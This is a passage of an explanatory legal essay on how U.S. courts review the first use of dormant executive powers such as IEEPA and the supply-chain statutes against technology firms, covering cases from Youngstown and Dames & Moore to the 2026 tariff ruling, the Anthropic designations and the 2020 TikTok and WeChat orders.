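# The first use of dormant executive powers against new technologies, and how courts and firms responded

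## What a dormant power is, and how courts review its first use

The United States Congress has given the executive branch many economic and security powers, mostly in wartime or after a scare, and it seldom repeals them. A dormant power is one that the executive holds in law but has never used, has not used for a long time, or has never used against a given kind of target. Its first use is the first time officials apply it to that kind of firm, product or conduct. In the past decade the target has often been a technology company. Officials have applied existing statutes to antivirus software, phone apps and cryptocurrency code, and in 2026 to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models.

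Some dormant powers have never been used. In 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress set up a special court for deporting suspected foreign terrorists, and according to The New Republic it "went unused from the start". Other powers were used often for a time and then fell into disuse. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the President detain or deport people with ties to an enemy nation in wartime. According to *Outdated and Dangerous*, from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants the act repealed, it was last used in wartime during the Second World War. President Trump invoked it again in March 2025, against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang.

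Officials use some other powers regularly but have never applied them to this sort of target. These powers matter most for technology firms and are the easiest to overlook. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict dealings that involve foreign interests. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) lists some of its earlier uses, including a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and another on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. In 2020 the government used IEEPA against apps for the first time, targeting two Chinese phone apps.

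The type of dormancy affects what a court can draw on. A power that has never been used has no precedents and perhaps no regulations. One last used in the 1940s has precedents from a period when judges gave wartime presidents considerable latitude. A statute in constant use has staff, forms, licensing offices and a run of court victories in other settings, so officials can quickly apply it somewhere new, and the government's lawyers can tell the judge that nothing unusual is happening.

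Two neighbouring things are different in law. When Congress passes a new statute, as it did in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok, nobody can doubt that it meant to reach that target. With a dormant power, the doubt about what Congress meant is usually the whole case. A President may also claim inherent power, meaning authority that comes straight from the Constitution with no statute behind it. (Constitutional lawyers have an older use of the phrase as well. Thurow, in *Dormant Powers*, uses it for powers that the Constitution grants and that Congress is not exercising, where the puzzle is what the states may do in the meantime.)

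### The statutes

Six statutes account for most of the first uses against technology firms.

| Statute | Enacted | Original purpose | Trigger | What the government may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | 1977 | Economic tools against foreign threats in peacetime | The President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Block, prohibit or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest |
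| Defense Production Act (DPA) | 1950 | Mobilising industry for the Korean War | The President judges the step necessary or appropriate for national defence; no emergency declaration | Put government orders first, allocate goods and facilities, demand information |
| CFIUS statute (section 721 of the DPA) | 1988, widened in 2007 and 2018 | Stopping foreign takeovers that endanger security | The President finds credible evidence that a foreign investor might impair national security and that other laws fall short | Suspend, block or undo the deal |
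| Export Control Reform Act | 2018 | A permanent basis for export controls, which had run for years on IEEPA | The Commerce Department decides that security or foreign policy calls for a control; no emergency declaration | Require a licence for an item, a destination, a buyer or a use |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 2011 defence authorisation act | Keeping sabotaged or counterfeit parts out of military systems | The defence secretary finds in writing that exclusion is necessary and milder measures are not reasonably available, and notifies Congress | Exclude a supplier from national security systems |
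| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | 2018 | Letting agencies keep risky information technology out of their systems | An agency head makes similar written findings, normally after notice to the supplier | Exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts |

The executive itself makes the finding that triggers each power in the table. IEEPA looks the most demanding because the President must first declare an emergency under a companion law, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But in practice Presidents declare emergencies easily, and dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first.

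The statutes in the last two rows are similar but worded differently. The military statute, as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Its 2018 counterpart, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers the risk from "any person" and adds the extraction of data. The 2018 law had little history when the Pentagon used it in 2026, and Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls it "rarely used".

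### The Steel Seizure case

The leading case on presidential power without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort, so he told Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's decision, the order rested on no specific statute, only on the President's general powers. In the trial court, Justice Department lawyer Holmes Baldridge relied on inherent power alone and told the judge that courts could not control it in an emergency, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

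Truman had a statute available in the DPA, then less than two years old, which let the government requisition property for defence through a set procedure. The government's lawyers dismissed that route as too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes but declined to enact one. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, within eight weeks of the seizure.

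Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the President's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. But later courts more often cite Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2014). Jackson sorted presidential action by its relation to Congress. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where Congress's passivity may sometimes be enough to let the act stand. The President's power is lowest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this category.

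In a dormant-power case, the two sides dispute which of these categories the order belongs in. The government cites a statute and claims the strongest category. The firm argues that the statute doesn't authorize the order, and if the judge agrees, the order falls into the twilight zone or the lowest category. Sometimes the firm can find a limit in the statute itself. IEEPA, for instance, doesn't let the President restrict informational materials, so an order that restricts them conflicts with Congress's will even if it cites IEEPA as its authority.

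Jackson, concurring in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, also worried that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

### Dames & Moore and the weight of silence

The first IEEPA emergency led to the case government lawyers like best. After militants took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran in November 1979, President Carter declared an emergency and froze Iranian assets. The deal that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to end American firms' lawsuits against Iran in U.S. courts, cancel the holds those firms had obtained on Iranian property, and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it money for work on a planned nuclear plant, sued to stop these measures.

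In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's text authorised the President to cancel the holds on the assets and transfer them. It acknowledged that neither IEEPA nor the Hostage Act of 1868 specifically authorised him to suspend the lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, because related laws showed that Congress accepted a broad role for the President in international crises, and because Congress had for generations gone along with presidents settling Americans' claims against foreign governments.

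That reasoning is less helpful to a government using a power for the first time. Congress's silence carried weight in 1981 because it concerned a long, open practice, and a first use has no such practice behind it. The government can still argue that Congress accepted broad executive action in the general area, but that is the looser part of the reasoning and the part that worries critics.

Bradley and Morrison (2012) argue that lawyers treat acquiescence too casually. The usual theory is that Congress's inaction means consent, which assumes that Congress has both the tools and the motive to defend its powers. One of those tools has grown weaker since *Dames & Moore* was decided in 1981, when the two houses could end a national emergency by a resolution that never went to the President. The Supreme Court struck down that type of device in 1983, and Congress now needs a joint resolution, which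 the President can veto. A majority of Congress may therefore want to end an emergency that Congress leaves in place. In 2026 the Court called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow".

### What a judge asks

Firms affected by the first use of a dormant power generally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute under which courts set aside agency action that is unlawful, unexplained or procedurally defective. The APA does not cover the President, so firms sue the departments that carry out the order.

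A court must first decide whether it may hear the case. The APA covers only final action, meaning a step that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. Even an informal statement can qualify. The California court treated a cabinet secretary's social media post as final because its text told contractors what they could no longer do. Congress can also bar review or assign it to a particular court. It exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from APA review, and it required challenges under the 2018 supply-chain statute to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Plaintiffs who file in the wrong court can lose even if they are right on the law. In the 2026 tariff litigation, the Supreme Court threw out a suit by two small businesses because they had filed in a district court instead of the Court of International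 Trade, while another group of plaintiffs won on the same argument the same day.

Courts next ask whether the statute covers the target. Until 2024 the government had an advantage here, because under *Chevron* (1984) judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts cited that case over 18,000 times in forty years, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may treat the agency's view as persuasive but not binding. Huang (2026) notes that judges had been especially lenient when the government claimed national security, and wants courts to use their new freedom to check the Treasury office that runs sanctions.

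But *Loper Bright* preserved much of the deference that courts give agencies. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) stresses that Congress may still give agencies discretion, and that courts still defer to an agency's use of that discretion, its policy choices and its factual findings. Courts defer even more on national security, because they consider judges poorly placed to second-guess predictions about sabotage or espionage.

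Much therefore depends on whether a dispute is about law or fact, and the line between them is not sharp. What "adversary" means in the military supply-chain statute is a legal question. Whether a given supplier might tamper with its product is a factual prediction, and courts defer much more to the government on those. The government's lawyers will try to present a case as a dispute about fact, and the firm's lawyers will try to present it as one about law. In the 2026 Anthropic cases, two courts reached opposite results, each under a different supply-chain statute. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case the government won.

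Courts also review whether an agency gave proper notice, and security agencies lose on this point more often than their reputation would suggest. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which normally means a warning and a chance to answer beforehand. The Defense Secretary publishes an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, and in 2024 the list included Hesai, a maker of laser sensors. A trial court upheld the listing, but Garcia (2026), writing for a panel of the D.C. Circuit, reversed. The government may skip advance notice if it can show a specific need for haste, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist financier would move the money, but a general appeal to national security is not enough. Without that showing, the agency must notify the firm in advance, disclose the unclassified material it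 means to rely on, and allow at least a written reply. A foreign entity with no real presence in the country, however, may have no due process rights.

The judge also reviews the agency's reasons. Under the APA, a decision is "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. The judge must assess the reasoning the agency had when it acted. The Pentagon listed the drone maker DJI in October 2022 and again in January 2024, both times without advance notice, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026). Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026) reports that a trial judge upheld the second listing by supplying reasoning the Pentagon had not given, and that the appeals court reversed in part on that ground.

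Courts can also reject a false reason, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it found from the record that the Commerce Department had contrived its stated ground for adding a citizenship question to the census. This precedent is well suited to first uses because officials who use an unfamiliar power in a hurry often decide on the order before they write the memorandum justifying it. But pretext is hard to prove in security cases. In *The Limits of Deference*, McPherson (2026) describes courts as giving the executive wide latitude on defence while warning that a hands-off approach would tempt it to claim a security reason for anything it wants to shield from review.

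An order that the statute plainly covers can still be unconstitutional, because Congress cannot authorise a violation of constitutional rights. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the State Department's designation of an Iranian opposition group as a terrorist organisation complied with the statute but violated due process. Technology firms most often add a First Amendment claim, arguing either that the order suppresses speech (an app carries its users' speech, and code can count as speech) or that the government is punishing the firm for something it said.

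### Relief, and the wait for it

A firm can win its legal argument and still remain on the blacklist. If the agency made a procedural error, the court may send the matter back to the agency and leave the order in force in the meantime. That happened to Hesai, and DJI was also still on the list after its appeal in August 2026, almost four years after the Pentagon first listed it. For a serious substantive error, courts usually vacate the order, which cancels it. A permanent injunction goes further and forbids the government to enforce the order.

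A final judgment takes months or years, and customers who need a supplier now will not wait. A preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a government action while the case is decided, therefore often matters more to the firm than the final judgment. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the firm must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. When the government is the defendant, judges treat the last two requirements as one.

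Courts in California and the rest of the Ninth Circuit apply a looser test. A firm that raises serious questions about the law can still get an injunction there if the hardships tip sharply in its favour, so where a firm sues can affect whether it gets one.

Firms seeking interim relief often struggle to show irreparable harm. Judges do not usually count lost revenue as irreparable because money can compensate for it, although the APA offers no damages and a firm may never recover what it lost. The D.C. Circuit has traditionally required a threat to the firm's survival. Loss of a constitutional right does count, which is one reason firms plead the First Amendment alongside their statutory arguments. Judges also weigh the government's security claim when they balance the two sides' interests, even if they doubt it. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic interim relief, weighing the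 "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in an active conflict (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Only weeks before, the California court had granted a preliminary injunction against the parallel designation.

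## Whether long disuse counts against a power

A firm facing the first use of a dormant power will almost always tell the judge that nobody has used the statute this way before. The firm reasons that the officials who run an old statute had every reason to know their powers and would have claimed this one if they had it. They never did, so the firm concludes that Congress probably did not grant it.

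If Congress never granted a power, we would expect officials not to use it. How strongly long disuse counts against the power therefore depends on how likely the disuse would have been if Congress had granted it. If officials wanted such a power year after year but kept using clumsier ways to get the same result, that is good evidence that they didn't think they had it. If the occasion to use it never arose, the disuse is hardly evidence at all.

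### From Bunte Brothers to major questions

The classic statement on disuse comes from *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition in interstate commerce, had ordered Bunte Brothers to stop selling candy within Illinois in packets that worked as a small lottery. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Commission had no power over sales inside one state, partly because it had claimed none for a quarter of a century. The Court reasoned that when officials who "presumably would be alert to exercise" a power never assert it, their inaction helps a judge decide whether Congress conferred it.

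Under the same passage, however, an agency does not lose a power that Congress actually granted just because it leaves the power unused. Disuse can help a judge interpret vague statutory language, but it cannot override clear language.

For decades, courts treated long disuse as one clue among many. *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) tied it to the size of the power claimed. The Environmental Protection Agency had read the Clean Air Act in a way that could have required federal permits for millions of small sources of greenhouse gases, including churches and shops. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that when an agency claims to find an unheralded power over much of the economy in a long-standing statute, courts greet the announcement with "a measure of skepticism." The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff opinions repeat this passage.

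In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court called this line of cases the major questions doctrine, which requires an official who claims a power of vast economic or political significance to show clear authorisation from Congress. The Court also quoted the *Bunte Brothers* passage. That year it blocked a vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans, noting that the workplace safety agency that issued it had adopted nothing similar in half a century.

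In *Bunte Brothers*, disuse helped the judges find the better reading of the statute. Under the major questions doctrine, it also helps trigger a stricter test, which the government can fail even when it has the better reading. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who supports the doctrine, says it makes a difference only in cases the government would otherwise win.

The Justices disagree about why such a test is legitimate. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress, because a President can veto any attempt to take a power back. Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats it as part of reading words in context, since a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy choices itself. The difference could matter for a dormant power. On Barrett's view, a good explanation for the disuse ought to weaken the firm's case, because it changes what a reader should infer from the disuse.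 On Gorsuch's view, the government still has to point to clear words in the statute.

### Learning Resources v. Trump

The largest test of the argument so far began in early 2025. President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, including a tariff of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. The combined rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property but doesn't mention tariffs or duties. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts ruled against the tariffs and then paused their rulings. Importers therefore kept paying until the Supreme Court decided the case on 20 February 2026.

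In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. She counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in IEEPA's key clause, which combine to make 99 possible actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so she thought it implausible that "regulate importation" did.

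But all six justices in the majority accepted the argument from disuse. The part of the opinion they all joined cites *Bunte Brothers* and calls the fact that no President had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA "strong evidence that it does not exist". So this older and more modest argument has a majority on the current Court, which the major questions doctrine did not have in this case.

The evidence for the third step was unusually good here. Throughout IEEPA's life, presidents had wanted tariffs and had imposed them on products from car tyres to washing machines, but always under other statutes, which variously require investigations, cap the rate or set a time limit. A President who could have avoided those limits by using IEEPA would have had every reason to do so. Presidents were also using IEEPA regularly, as Gorsuch cites a count of about 4.5 executive orders a year under it since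 1990.

Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He denied that the power was new. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10% tariff on almost all imports, and his lawyers defended it in court under the Trading with the Enemy Act. An appeals court upheld the tariff in 1975, and two years later Congress copied the Act's words about regulating importation into IEEPA. Between those two events, the Supreme Court unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a statute that allowed him to "adjust" imports.

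Kavanaugh answered that, since 1977, Presidents had seldom declared an emergency that tariffs would help to solve. IEEPA, he wrote, was never a "use-it-or-lose-it source of emergency authority". He also thought the majority's reading produced an absurd result, because a President could ban every import from China but couldn't charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress.

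Kavanaugh's explanation for the gap is hard to accept. Trump's own order described the trade deficits as "large and persistent", so earlier Presidents had faced much the same problem, but they had never used IEEPA tariffs against it. Kavanaugh's point about Nixon is much stronger because it concerns what Congress knew when it wrote the law.

### Where each step can fail

How long officials have had occasion to use a power matters more than how old the statute is. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, but no President could have used it against a phone app until phone apps existed. For AI models that people reach over the internet, officials have had only a few years in which they could have acted and didn't. If a lawyer tells a judge that the government has not done this in almost fifty years, most of those years prove nothing, because there were no such models to act against.

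A new problem doesn't always excuse long disuse, though. Covid-19 was new in 2020, and the Court still held the workplace agency's half-century of inaction against it. The agency could have issued a broad public health rule before then but never had. Much therefore depends on how a judge describes the power. A power to block a phone app has too short a history to show anything, but officials had decades to claim a power to cut Americans off from a foreign communications service. Novelty can also count directly against the government. Gorsuch, concurring in *West Virginia*, called the use of an old statute on a new and different problem a possible warning sign that the agency lacks clear authority.

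The second step, that officials never claimed the power, is a question of fact and can be hard to settle. Nixon's proclamation cited two ordinary trade laws, and his lawyers raised the Trading with the Enemy Act only after importers sued. Roberts called this an after-the-fact defence. Kavanaugh thought Nixon had avoided naming the statute out of courtesy to allies. It also matters whether officials denied having a power or just did not use it. Kavanaugh pointed out that no administration, as far as the parties had shown, ever read IEEPA to exclude tariffs. That is fair, but government lawyers rarely write opinions disclaiming powers that nobody has asked about.

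The third step is hardest to defend for emergency powers. Congress writes them for use only when something goes badly wrong, so years without use may show only that nothing did. The government made a version of this point in *Learning Resources* when it asked the Court to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. Roberts refused, as the Court had in 2023 when President Biden relied on an emergency law to cancel $430 billion of student debt. But requiring clear wording for emergency powers does not make their disuse evidence of what Congress meant. IEEPA was a poor case for arguing that no emergency had arisen, since Presidents have invoked it more than 70 times. A statute that had gone unused would be a better one. Officials may also hold back because a measure is costly, or because they fear losing in court and setting a precedent.

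Even if the first three steps hold, Congress may have approved the power later. When it re-enacts a law knowing how officials and courts have read it, judges sometimes presume that it adopted that reading. Kavanaugh relied mainly on this argument, citing a 1977 House committee report that mentioned both Nixon's tariff and the ruling that upheld it. The majority answered that Congress adopts a court's interpretation only when it is well settled, and that one ruling by a specialised appeals court was not enough. It added that the committee had complained in the same report that Presidents had turned the old law into something quite different from what Congress envisaged in 1917. Even a reader who accepts the majority's rule may find its use of the report a little convenient, because Congress kept the law's wording despite that complaint.

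### National security and foreign affairs

Orders against technology firms usually rest on a claim of national security, and Kavanaugh argues that the major questions doctrine should not apply in that area. In his 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a domestic fund that subsidises phone and internet service, he wrote that the doctrine "does not reflect ordinary congressional intent" on national security or foreign policy. His tariff dissent repeats the passage.

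Kavanaugh argues that the doctrine's two justifications are weaker in foreign affairs. The first is that courts should be wary when Congress hands its lawmaking power to the executive, but courts have long allowed much broader grants in foreign affairs than at home. The second is that Congress normally keeps large decisions for itself. In foreign affairs it often deliberately leaves them to the President, because it can't predict what a hostile government will do and wants the President to be able to respond. Kavanaugh adds that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. If it had, he says, the government would almost certainly have lost *Dames & Moore*, the Iranian claims case, and *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court let the military detain an American citizen under a law that authorised force but did not mention detention.

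Gorsuch replied that both cases involved powers the President already shares with Congress under the Constitution, such as command of the armed forces. Where the President has some authority of his own, a vague statute may be enough. The government had conceded that he has none over peacetime tariffs, so any power to impose them had to come from Congress. Gorsuch also warned that almost anything can be called foreign affairs. Climate change and pandemics cross borders, and the Court has applied the doctrine to both. Kavanaugh countered that "inherent" and "independent" presidential power have no fixed meaning, so Gorsuch's test would be chaotic to apply. Both justices quoted the same 2024 law review article, by Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, for opposite conclusions, and it supports each of them in part. Bradley and Goldsmith expect the doctrine to apply with less force in foreign affairs,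 but they also write that IEEPA has no obvious connection to the President's independent powers.

Gorsuch's line is easier to defend, but it would awkwardly divide the orders that technology firms face. An order about what the military buys might escape the doctrine because it draws on the President's role as commander-in-chief. The doctrine applies in full to a tariff. An export restriction falls somewhere in between, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce while the President conducts diplomacy.

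The votes leave the question open. Kavanaugh counts at most three Justices who would apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. The three dissenters would not, and Kagan's group ruled against the President without using the doctrine. A firm is safer arguing first that the ordinary meaning of the statute doesn't cover the order, and offering the disuse as evidence of that meaning.

Scale is another reason to argue from disuse rather than from the major questions doctrine. The government projected that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and Roberts remarked that these stakes dwarfed those of earlier major questions cases. An order against one company will seldom have stakes that large. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech has invoked the doctrine against the June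 2026 export order on two of Anthropic's models. The shutdown that followed the order cut off users worldwide for 18 days, a major disruption for a software product but a small one compared with a tax on nearly all imports. The *Bunte Brothers* argument does not require large stakes, and that case concerned one candy maker.

Commentators also differ on how far the tariff ruling reaches. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* sees it as weakening the assumption that Presidents may fill the gaps in broadly worded foreign affairs laws. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant. The opinion favours the narrow reading, because the Court declined to say what else the power to regulate importation includes and listed blocking imports among the things IEEPA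 does allow.

### A tariff law and a tobacco rule

Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the President impose duties of up to 50% on goods from countries that put American commerce at a disadvantage. When the Court decided *Learning Resources*, no President had ever imposed one. Presidents with a trade grievance could use newer laws instead, such as section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 338 expressly authorizes duties and caps them, so more than ninety years of disuse gives a court no reason to doubt that the power exists. Kavanaugh listed it among the statutes a President could use instead of IEEPA.

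The Food and Drug Administration's power over tobacco went unused for a different reason. The agency had said repeatedly that it had no jurisdiction, and Congress passed a series of tobacco laws on that understanding. Yet Congress had let the agency regulate drugs, defined broadly enough to include any non-food product meant to change how the body works, and Gorsuch acknowledges that nicotine fits that definition. When the agency changed its mind and tried to regulate cigarettes, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it could not.

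## IEEPA and digital products: TikTok, WeChat and Tornado Cash

Importers defeated the IEEPA tariffs by arguing that the statute's general words do not include a power to tax. The technology cases under IEEPA mostly depended on narrower wording. The statute exempts certain kinds of communication and lets the President act only on "property". TikTok, three of its users and a group of cryptocurrency users each won on one of those limits, so their judges did not have to decide what decades of disuse implied.

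### How an IEEPA order works

The emergency declaration that IEEPA requires can be very general. President Trump's declaration of 15 May 2019 concerned foreign-controlled information and communications technology and named no country, company or product. Fifteen months later he relied on it to act against TikTok and WeChat without declaring a new emergency. Judges tend to treat the declaration itself as a political matter, but they review whether the measures that follow stay within the statute.

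IEEPA requires only that a foreign party have "any interest" in the property, so even a slight stake is enough. A Chinese parent company's ownership of an American app easily meets that test. But there must still be some property, and few people thought that requirement worth arguing about until the Treasury sanctioned software that had no owner.

The President usually delegates the details. In most programmes the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts a person or company on a public list, and everyone subject to American jurisdiction must freeze the listed party's assets and stop dealing with them. For TikTok and WeChat, Trump gave the job to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, who published lists of particular services that firms could no longer supply.

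Either kind of order works mainly through third parties. A federal court in Maine, in its *Order granting PI* (2025), lists IEEPA's penalties as civil fines of up to $250,000, criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. App stores and hosting companies are unlikely to risk those penalties to keep one customer, so an order can shut down a foreign app in the United States without the government acting against its owner.

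### The Berman Amendment and personal communications

IEEPA has always denied the President power over "any postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that transfers nothing of value. In 1988 Congress added an exception for information and informational materials, known as the Berman Amendment after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman. The government had been seizing magazines and books from countries under embargo, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for Cuban publications, according to *Tiktok Inc. v. Trump* (Nichols, 2020).

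Before 1988, courts had generally let such measures stand because they saw any harm to the flow of books as incidental to a trade embargo. Congress responded by barring the President from regulating or prohibiting the import or export of these materials "directly or indirectly". In 1994 it added CD-ROMs to the list of examples and inserted the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The list, which Congress did not mean to be complete, also includes films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds.

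The exception doesn't protect defence secrets covered by the Espionage Act, or some exports that the government already controls under other laws. OFAC has also interpreted the exception to cover only materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of a deal.

Two appeals courts had considered the limits of the exemption for informational materials before the TikTok cases. In *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), a businessman who wanted to import Cuban political posters argued that restrictions on travel to Cuba indirectly regulated his trade. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because the travel rules were meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency and their connection to the posters was too tangential. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), which involved a chemical engineer who had dealt with Iranian companies, the Third Circuit upheld OFAC's rule about finished materials. It concluded that the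 government may not restrict mass-produced works but may restrict works made to one buyer's specifications.

The U.S. government sometimes uses the exception in its own defense. In its *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), it cited the Berman Amendment in arguing that plaintiffs challenging an IEEPA sanctions order on free-speech grounds faced no real threat of prosecution and so had no standing to sue.

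### The orders of August 2020

On 6 August 2020 Trump signed two orders under the 2019 emergency, one on TikTok and one on WeChat. TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, had over 100 million American users. WeChat, a messaging, social media and payment app owned by the Chinese company Tencent, had about 19 million regular users in the United States. The orders prohibited transactions with the two owners and gave Ross 45 days to decide which transactions were covered. A separate order on 14 August, under the foreign-investment statute, required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

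Trump said he was acting against each app because China might obtain Americans' data and use it to track federal employees or build files for blackmail, and because the Communist Party might use the app for censorship and disinformation. A Commerce Department memorandum added that ByteDance was subject to a Chinese law that lets intelligence agencies take over a firm's equipment, had put more than 130 party committee members in management posts, and kept a backup of American users' data in Singapore with Alibaba, another Chinese company.

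Ross published his lists on 18 September. They barred app stores from offering or updating TikTok from 27 September, and barred anyone from supplying it with hosting, content delivery or direct internet connections, or using its code in other software, from 12 November. The WeChat list was similar but also banned payments, and all of it was to take effect on 20 September. The lists applied only to "business-to-business transactions", and for TikTok Ross expressly exempted the exchange of information among users. The Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023) explains this drafting as an attempt to avoid the statute's exceptions. But Ross undercut that attempt by saying publicly that WeChat would, for all practical purposes, be shut down in the United States.

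### WeChat and the First Amendment

WeChat's users brought the first successful challenge. They initially argued that Trump's order was unconstitutionally vague because it banned "transactions" without defining them. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco rejected this argument on Friday 18 September, the day Ross's list defined the term. She heard a renewed request the next day (Pettersson 2020) and granted an injunction that Saturday, the day before the ban was due to take effect.

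Evidence from users who had no good substitute for WeChat persuaded Beeler. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2020) describes a nonprofit that provided mental health services to Chinese immigrants through WeChat, where it had a group of 420 members and kept its patients' records. Many patients were elderly or spoke little English, and most could not manage other apps. China blocks Facebook and WhatsApp, so WeChat was many users' only way to reach contacts there.

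Beeler found "serious questions" under the First Amendment and hardships that favoured the users, which was enough under the Ninth Circuit's looser test. Closing the app looked to her like censorship in advance. Even if the ban was content-neutral, and so faced only intermediate scrutiny, the government had to show that it did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. She accepted that China's activities raised significant security concerns but found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them. Australia, for instance, had banned the app only from government devices.

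For their statutory claim, the users relied on the exception for personal communications and did not press the Berman Amendment. Beeler could not conclude from the record before her that the claim was likely to succeed. Eight days later, TikTok made both arguments to a different judge and won on both.

### TikTok and the statutory limits

Judge Carl Nichols heard TikTok's request to block the ban on Sunday 27 September 2020, hours before app stores had to remove the app. He suspended that first prohibition the same day and left those due in November for later.

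In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned that the videos, photographs, art and news people post on TikTok are informational materials, or close analogues of them. The government argued that it had regulated only business dealings, not users. Nichols replied that Congress had extended the exception for informational materials to commercial materials, which would make no sense if a ban on commercial dealings could never violate it. He found that the purpose and effect of the prohibitions was to reduce the number of American users to zero, which at least indirectly regulated their posts.

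The government argued that TikTok messages fell outside IEEPA's exception for personal communications because TikTok profits from having users, so the messages transferred something of value. Nichols thought this reading would erase the exception, because every letter adds some value to the business of the carrier that delivers it, and Congress plainly meant to protect letters.

The government's strongest argument was that Congress could not have meant to create an "IEEPA-free zone" in which a foreign government might come to dominate the country's data services. Nichols conceded that the argument had some force but found no support for it in the text, since Congress had protected news wires, which a foreign adversary could also exploit. His concession matters because such a gap in the statute gives Congress a reason to legislate.

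TikTok also had unusually strong evidence of irreparable harm. It had been adding 424,000 American users a day, and people who leave a social network seldom come back, so even a ban later reversed in court would have done permanent damage.

### Marland: judging an order by its effect

Three people who earned money from TikTok videos sued separately in Philadelphia. One charged between $5,000 and $10,000 per video, and another had 2.7 million followers. Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them a temporary order on 26 September, partly because they had not shown irreparable harm from the ban on new downloads. On 30 October she granted a nationwide injunction against the November prohibitions, which would have disabled the app for people who already had it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Appeal* (2020) includes her opinion as an attachment.

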